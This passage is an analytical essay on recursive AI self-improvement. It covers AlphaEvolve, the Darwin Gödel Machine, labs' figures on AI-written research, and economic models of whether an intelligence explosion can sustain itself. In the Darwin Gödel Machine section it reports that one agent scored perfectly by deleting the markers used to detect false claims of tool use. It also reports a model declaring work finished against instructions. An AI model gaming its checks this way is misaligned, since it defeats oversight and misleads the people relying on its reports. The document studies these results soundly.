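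LeCun's case for specialisation, described earlier, is similar to Kelly's. Language models largely support Hassabis's reply about general architectures. Developers have used one recipe to train models that write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs, though each model is better at some of these than others.

Alexander offers a more modest defence of the word "intelligence", comparing it to "strength". We can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother without a theory of pure strength, because he would beat her at boxing, weightlifting and almost any other test. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. The word is useful because different kinds of strength tend to go together. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands, and one of 0.72 between their verbal and mathematical scores on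 the SAT, an American university entrance test. GPT-4 also scored higher than GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT.

A correlation of 0.72 leaves almost half of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. It also comes from people, whose brains are similar, and abilities could correlate differently in machines. But Alexander's claim is about usefulness, and there is direct evidence of it for language models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that this index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. An index that tracks training compute so closely must capture something, though benchmarks cover only what people have chosen to test.

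Alexander thinks this is enough for an intelligence explosion to make sense. He imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still, whether or not strength is a single thing. (He adds that this shows only that the idea is coherent, and not that an explosion will happen.)

The models of 2026 are uneven in the way Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers' own tests show that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 set a record that required a good grasp of recent research on optimisers. It also repeatedly declared its work finished and waited for a person, despite explicit instructions not to, and once lost two and a half hours by doing so.

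Such gaps matter for self-improvement only if they affect the work of building better AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from those useful in the rest of the economy, and show that progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate without progress in the broader ones. A model might therefore start Good's loop even if it cannot run a shop or comfort a child. But weak debugging might prevent a model from starting the loop, however well it optimises, because building better AI requires both skills.

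## AI systems that do AI research

The skills needed to build better AI don't all have to belong to one system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that specialised systems would take over AI research one task at a time, and that progress would speed up as they did. If he is right, recursive self-improvement requires neither a single principle of intelligence nor a machine that rewrites itself.

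### Drexler's services

Drexler treats AI systems as products that provide services, such as translating a text. Developing a new AI system consists of tasks that other AI systems can do, so it is a service they can provide too. Each system that automates part of the research helps people build more systems, including some that automate further parts. Drexler calls the eventual result comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that could do almost anything people wanted because it could develop whatever service was missing.

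In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole development process. A program that lacks a skill doesn't have to modify itself, since the process can supply another program that has it. Drexler concluded that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion does not involve self-transforming agents. He expected superintelligent services to exist before such agents were likely to appear. He did not think this made AI safe, because people could misuse the services or use them to build dangerous agents.

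Kruel had also expected AI to grow out of specialised systems, and he took this as a reason to expect slow progress. Drexler's model shows why that doesn't follow. If specialised systems can do research on specialised systems, each improvement can speed up the next.

Drexler restated the idea more recently in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, on his blog AI Prospects. One of his examples is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, researchers need its gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors. They once derived the formulas by hand for every family of models. Once software did this automatically, many more people could try new designs. Drexler writes that removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain, but removing all of them would be a revolution.

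He also answers Kruel's doubt that narrow programs can combine. Coordinating tools is itself a task, so in principle the combined system can be general even if no single tool is. But the coordinators he describes today are language models, which understand requests, write code and operate other tools, and all of them come from one general learning recipe. His model does not require a single self-improving agent, but in practice it now depends heavily on a general learner.

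### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, resembles one of Drexler's services. It improves computer programs by a kind of artificial evolution:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs the program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier versions from a database and shows them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini language models.
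3. The models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new version.
5. Promising versions go into the database and serve as material for later rounds. The database also preserves some variety, since a slightly worse program may lead to a much better one.

The method has produced new results on problems where a computer can score an answer exactly. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dates from 1969.

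Its effect on AI development has been more modest. A rule it wrote for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The system also sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. Gemini thus helped shorten its own training, a small example of recursive self-improvement.

These figures also show why the gains flatten. A 23% speed-up cuts an operation's running time by about 19%. If that shortened the training run by 1%, the operation took up about 5% of the run, so even making it infinitely fast would save only about 5%. To save more, AlphaEvolve has to find another operation to improve.

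A 1% saving also does little for the next round. By the scaling law for small transformers given earlier, 1% more computing power reduces the removable part of a model's loss by less than 0.1%. A model improved that little will hardly be better at proposing changes. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loop took months. Gemini does not learn during the search, and people still choose the problems and write the evaluators.

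### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same month, does rewrite its own code. They named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the DGM makes a change and tests the result.

The DGM starts with one coding agent, a language model with surrounding code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent studies records of its performance on a benchmark, then edits its own surrounding code. The new version attempts the benchmark's tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Keeping weaker agents lets the search return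 to a branch that at first looked unpromising.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs from open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible but ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The agents improved less when the researchers removed the archive or had a fixed agent make all the changes. This is evidence of feedback, in which agents that were better at coding were also better at changing themselves.

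The DGM's language model and the rules for running its archive stayed fixed. Better tools can help a model use the ability it has, but they cannot add much to that ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum within two years as new models came out. People and new models therefore raised scores much further than the DGM could by rewriting the code around an old model.

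The DGM also had a problem like one Lenat had seen in EURISKO. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

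The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes a March survey of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, but the company did not get four years' worth of AI progress from it.

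Anthropic also gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of these gains depends on how much waste the original program contains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, the best models working alone gained very little.

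Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier. But on 127 occasions when researchers had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

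OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers were running a record number of experiments each, though the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Agents still needed a lot of help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning accounted for very little of what agents wrote.

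System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, do not always cover the AI research those models have done. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card does not mention Sol's contribution.

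None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law shows why the difference matters. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest continues at its old speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Doing 80% of the work eight times as fast makes the whole process 3.3 times as fast, and even doing that 80% instantly makes it only 5 times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Anthropic has already encountered this limit, since people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

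Favaro and Clark suggest that setting the direction of research is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, automating the rest could make progress up to 20 times faster. They also argue that AI advances mostly through small steps, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. New ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. On this view, AI could greatly speed up its own development without discovering any new principle. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounted for most of the measured gain in efficiency. If the rare ideas matter that much, automating the work between them will help less than its share of researchers' time suggests.

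### Shadow evaluations

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve. To test open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues devised the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a strong paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

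They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data in a table differ systematically from the data a model learned from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics chips.

Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but the agents did nearly all of the engineering on their own, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

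The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. In the other, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, although it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who had worked on the question, called this "a huge leap".

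The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and over fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Developers might be able to use AI reviewers to train better research agents through reinforcement learning, but only if the reviewers can recognise good work. Both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers can do this or would have rejected any paper they were given.

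After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around the agents, much as the DGM improves its own. Fable relied too heavily on a single run and made broad changes that did not fix the main problems. The DGM could compare many agents on many short tasks, but a research project takes days and produces one result that is hard to score, so a self-improving system has far less to learn from.

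Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software. The model found real data of the right kind, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little money to test the best one properly. It also failed to make a new contribution.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit something rather than report that they had failed. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. Still, the papers' faults were basic enough that a friendlier grader would probably have rejected them too.

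### Results since the summer

Later tests have found much the same weakness, with some signs of progress. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the human-made technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent models achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

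In a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible, Claude Fable added new ideas to the best existing program, according to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from an older program and got most of their speedup by shortening its training schedule.

Agents do much better when a benchmark measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, out of a model. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not help. The agents' best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used.

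Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes the FrontierML benchmark, which gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing for a machine-learning task. The stronger agents reliably got better results when they had more money. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. Maier reports that they were good at finding mistakes, particularly when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

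AI can have new ideas, since AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics. But a proof checker cannot determine whether a result in AI research matters, and agents are still weak at judging this.

### Explosion, fizzle or bottleneck

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss where automated AI research might lead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past one another because they had different models of research in mind.

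| Model | What happens as AI takes over research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Research becomes 20% more productive, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive, and each bottleneck soon gives way |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but the gains are too small to keep compounding, and ability levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | A few tasks resist automation and limit the pace of the whole |
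| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do |

Participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed about how likely it was. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away what the other finds. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one person may blame a lack of general intelligence and another may blame poor software that will soon be fixed. If AI automates more tasks each year, a sceptic can reply that those were the easy ones. The laboratories' figures are ambiguous too, since agents that write most of the code but do little of the planning are as consistent with the early part of an explosion as with a speedup limited by Amdahl's law.

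In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are now central to building their successors, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, and a change that improves a model on one task can easily make it worse on others.

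Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher can get a lot from three or four at once, but few can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to try similar things. Finally, people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

The coordination problem he raises is the easiest to overcome. Anthropic's agents lost track of their work on Fermat's Last Theorem until they had a better platform, and 1,000 of them later worked on it together. But the known proof divided that job into parts and Lean checked each one, while the search for a better AI can't be divided as neatly.

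How much a larger workforce would achieve also depends on how many improvements are left to find. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Amodei's estimate that efficiency rises fourfold a year and considers a laboratory with ten times as many researchers, most of them automated. If a vast number of easy improvements remain, the yearly gain might rise to 40-fold. If people have already been finding most of the practical ones, it might only double to eightfold, or rise by a fifth to 4.8-fold. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that a large automated workforce could lead to a wide range of outcomes. The threshold at which such gains would sustain themselves is a separate question for the economics of research.

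### Problems from the outside world

Even a laboratory that fully automated its research might not get a generally superintelligent AI. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at solving problems without problems to practise on, and that for most kinds of work those problems are found outside the data centre. Programmers leave behind code, which a model can practise on. For most other work, the written record contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

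Simulations would not solve this, in his view, because an AI cannot check a simulation of something it does not yet understand. Some of the information does not exist until people act, so no computer can work out which products customers will choose before they have formed their preferences. An isolated AI would therefore keep raising its scores on tests that had stopped measuring what they were meant to measure. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

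He also points out that companies add skills to their models piece by piece. One supplier of practice environments for reinforcement learning has described an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single observed failure. But this work can also be automated. An employee of a leading company told the CSET workshop that he was using AI tools to generate about a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made himself.

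Participants at the workshop disagreed about how well skill in AI research would carry over to other fields. Some thought it obvious that a system able to automate AI research could do most other things. Others expected each new field to need its own data, and often slow experiments in which each result determines what to test next. A model that learned from far fewer examples would shorten the delay this causes. Reed replies that researchers would need to test a model on a varied set of real problems to tell whether it could learn this way.

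His argument applies least to AI research. The code, the training runs and most of the experiments are already inside the data centre, so AI could become much better at building AI before it learned to run a company or develop a drug. It would still need a way to tell whether each new model was really better, and the AI companies' customers supply much of that information.

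## Diminishing returns and the strength of feedback

Good ideas would get harder to find even in a laboratory run entirely by AI, as they do in every research field. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel called intelligence "merely an effective searchlight for unknown unknowns". Greater intelligence can reach more distant discoveries, but each discovery may also lie further from the last. An explosion requires that reach to grow faster than the distance between discoveries, and Kruel saw no reason to assume that it would. He thought a rational machine might even decide that more intelligence was not worth the resources and use them to pursue its goals directly.

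This objection applies whether or not intelligence has a single principle. It is close to antigonus's condition that each designer must find the next step easier than the previous designer found the last one. Economists have since expressed it as an equation and begun to measure the equation's terms.

### Thorstad's pond

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the objection in much more detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI could approach the human level, but he doubts that the growth of its intelligence would keep accelerating through many rounds of self-improvement.

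Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved over 40 drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), economists who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. They found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that returns diminish because of the problems, not the people working on them, so AIs doing research would face diminishing returns too.

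Three of Thorstad's other reasons concern limits. A single process that nobody can speed up will hold back all the others. Chip factories and power supplies take time to build, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Ability may also grow much more slowly than resources, since exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting. Finally, he wants extraordinary evidence for such an extraordinary claim, because growth that looks explosive often stops. For example, a famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth in world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

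The argument about linear gains is weak because it depends on the units. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so progress that is linear in ratings is exponential in odds.

The fishing argument is much stronger, but it shows only that each advance takes more research than the last. Moore's law continued for decades because research effort grew. AI that speeds up research adds to that effort, so the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty.

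Thorstad is right that Chalmers never showed this. Chalmers's main evidence was that a fairly small difference between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they could design. That is one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the contest between effort and difficulty as a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

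rate of change of intelligence = effort ÷ resistance

Effort is the skilled work that goes into improving a system, and resistance is the amount of effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low resistance, but Thorstad replies that they apply only to the early stages of improvement. For example, engineers who had just copied a human brain into a computer could probably make some quick improvements, but that is no reason to expect the improvements to continue for long.

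*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2015) showed how much the growth of an AI's intelligence depends on resistance to improvement. Suppose an AI works on improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. Its intelligence grows exponentially if resistance is constant, but only linearly if resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the increases in effort and resistance cancel out.

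Benthall then argued that resistance to improving prediction is very high. A system that predicts by updating on evidence can improve by calculating more exactly or faster, starting with better assumptions, or finding better data. Exactness and speed have upper limits, and better data must come from the outside world. He also argued that a system cannot intelligently improve its starting assumptions, because by definition it has not learned them.

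These limits are real, but Benthall did not estimate how far away they are. His argument about initial assumptions also seems to rule out improvements that have already happened. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer changed the assumptions that language models start training with, and researchers found the better design by experiment. An AI could find a better design for its successor in the same way.

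### The growth condition

Benthall's two cases belong to a larger family. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is easier to measure than intelligence, and suppose that it improves at a rate of:

dA/dt = k · A^φ

The constant k includes the number of researchers and their computing power, which stay fixed for now. The exponent φ combines two effects. Past discoveries help researchers make new ones, which raises φ, but they also use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

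Integrating the equation from A to 2A gives the time for one doubling:

[2^(1−φ) − 1] · A^(1−φ) / [k(1 − φ)]

Only A^(1−φ) changes from one doubling to the next, so each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. When φ is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
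|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |

Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration only if φ is greater than 1. If φ is below 1, efficiency still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If φ is above 1, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is 7.7 years when φ is 1.2. No real process can do this, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

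The record of chip research fits a φ of about 0.8. At that value, researchers can keep doublings equally long only by increasing their effort by 15% each time. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, which would have required roughly a 20-fold increase in effort, close to the eighteen-fold that Bloom and colleagues found. (This assumes that twice the effort brings twice the progress at any given level of technology.)

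### Adding AI to the loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation of this kind and add a second loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around the second loop gives its strength, and acceleration requires:

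direct effect of efficiency on the pace of discovery + (effect of AI ability on the pace of discovery × effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.4%. It also raises AI ability by 2%, and each 1% rise in ability raises the pace of discovery by 0.2%. The total effect on the pace of discovery is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.8%. Because this is less than 1%, progress slows in percentage terms. If AI becomes more useful in research and 0.2 rises to 0.35, the total becomes 1.1% and progress accelerates, even though ideas are as hard to find as before.

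To make the condition easier to measure, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI labour and computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort. Let s be the direct effect of efficiency, λ the effect of research effort on the pace of discovery, e the effect of AI ability on research effort, and c the effect of efficiency on AI ability. The condition is then s + λ·e·c > 1. Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s, which is positive if the direct effect is too weak to cause acceleration alone, gives:

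[λ / (1 − s)] × e × c > 1

The first factor is the returns to research, the percentage gain in efficiency from each 1 per cent increase in research effort. The fishing-out effect Thorstad describes lowers this factor, but the other two may be large enough to compensate.

This form also avoids much of the argument over whether intelligence has a single scale. Stretching the scale so that every gain in ability looks twice as large doubles c and halves e, so their product stays the same. The condition still needs some measure of ability, but the spacing of the scale does not affect the result.

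Good was therefore wrong to treat the explosion as certain, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Even if AI can do all the research, diminishing returns or a bottleneck could keep the product below 1.

### Many parts and one slow part

The condition doesn't require a single principle of intelligence. The gains in efficiency could come from one discovery or from ten thousand small ones, as long as they arrive quickly enough. But having many parts can stall the process in another way, if AI is good at improving some of them and bad at others.

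Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that an AI system needs, whose computing costs add up. Cost is the inverse of efficiency, so:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ both equal 1, overall efficiency A is 1/2. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises A to 0.91, a gain of 82%. Making it infinitely efficient only doubles A, to 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too.

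The share of parts that AI can improve matters more than the number of parts. If a system has a thousand equally costly parts and AI can improve 999 of them without limit, overall efficiency can rise a thousandfold. If it can improve only 500, efficiency can at most double. Kruel suggests that intelligence is modular, but this would be a serious obstacle only if AI could not improve a large share of the modules. The formula also assumes that the total cost is the sum of the parts' costs. When two improvements multiply each other's benefits, progress on one helps even if the other stalls.

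Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient on that chip. Another example is matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in neural networks. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes mathematicians' hope of reducing this to about n². By then, decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

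For n = 10,000, the three exponents give 10¹² steps for the school method, 10⁹ for the best possible method and 10⁸ for the one mathematicians had hoped for. By this measure, even a superintelligence could not close the tenfold gap between the last two. These figures ignore constant factors, which can outweigh the exponent for matrices of realistic size. The proof limits only this one operation, not algorithmic efficiency as a whole, because a better network design could reach the same ability with fewer or smaller multiplications.

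A commenter on Kruel's post suggested a more general limit. Designing circuits and managing memory involve problems that take rapidly longer to solve as they get larger, whichever known method is used, so self-improvement might soon take too much computation. The commenter admitted that typical cases could be much easier than the worst ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the argument also leaves out constant factors, additional resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

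### Narrow and broad acceleration

The feedback loop depends only on the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms. Progress in the broad abilities useful in the economy might not accelerate with the loop if each doubling of efficiency improved them less than the one before.

Suppose the feedback through narrow abilities totals 1.2. Each 1% rise in efficiency then makes efficiency's own growth rate 0.2% higher. But suppose the same 1% also makes broad ability 0.3% less responsive to efficiency, perhaps because suitable training data are running out. The growth rate of broad ability then falls by about 0.1%. AI would improve at optimising code at an accelerating rate, while its progress in running a business slowed.

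Chalmers relied on a correlation between a self-improving capacity G and a capacity H that people care about, and this is one way that correlation could weaken. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might produce solutions to famous mathematical problems but little progress in messier fields. It could become broad if the system found, for example, an algorithm that learns from much less data.

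Broad ability also matters because AI companies can use what they earn from customers to buy chips and data, which makes the next models better. This economic loop might push the total feedback above 1 when algorithms alone could not. It is slower, though, because companies have to build data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in America.

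### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the three factors:

1. Returns to research are about 1. Efficiency has tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing power for experiments.
2. The effect of efficiency on AI ability is about 6.5. They measure ability with Epoch AI's index and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. In Epoch's data, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points.
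3. The effect of AI ability on research effort is unknown, so they calculate what it would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would have reached the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in the survey mentioned earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then just under 0.6, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

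The fourfold figure probably overstates the gain, partly because research also depends on experiments that more productive staff don't automatically speed up. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

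The result is just as sensitive to the speed of algorithmic progress. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold each year, which would put returns to research at 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be strong enough. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold gain for small models would raise the threshold to about 37%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the estimate assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

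The factor of 6.5 is also uncertain, because new algorithms may help mainly when developers also increase training compute, as Gundlach's experiments suggest. If so, better algorithms will add less to ability when compute is fixed. In the extreme case, ability would stop rising until more chips arrived. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed amount, they might look for different ones.

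Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists involved, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging how close the threshold is.

### Returns when AI does all the research

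The condition is simpler if AI can fully replace human researchers. Halving the computing power needed to run an AI researcher lets a laboratory run twice as many on the same chips. Research effort then grows in proportion to efficiency, so e × c equals 1 and acceleration depends only on whether the returns to research exceed 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) studied this case and concluded that software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which would be enough for acceleration without new chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares their estimate with his own and with those of Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

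| Estimate | Evidence | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) |

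Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress probably came from running more experiments.

By the same measure, chip research had returns of about 5, since an eighteen-fold increase in effort brought about 21 doublings. So Thorstad's example of diminishing returns comes from a field that would have passed this test easily. Chip progress did not explode, because better chips did not produce more chip researchers. If AI can do the research, better chips may now produce more researchers, but past returns do not guarantee that the easy gains will last.

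### Whether researchers can replace experiments

An AI laboratory with a million automated researchers might still have too few chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They used the elasticity of substitution, which is how much the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing experiments carefully, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

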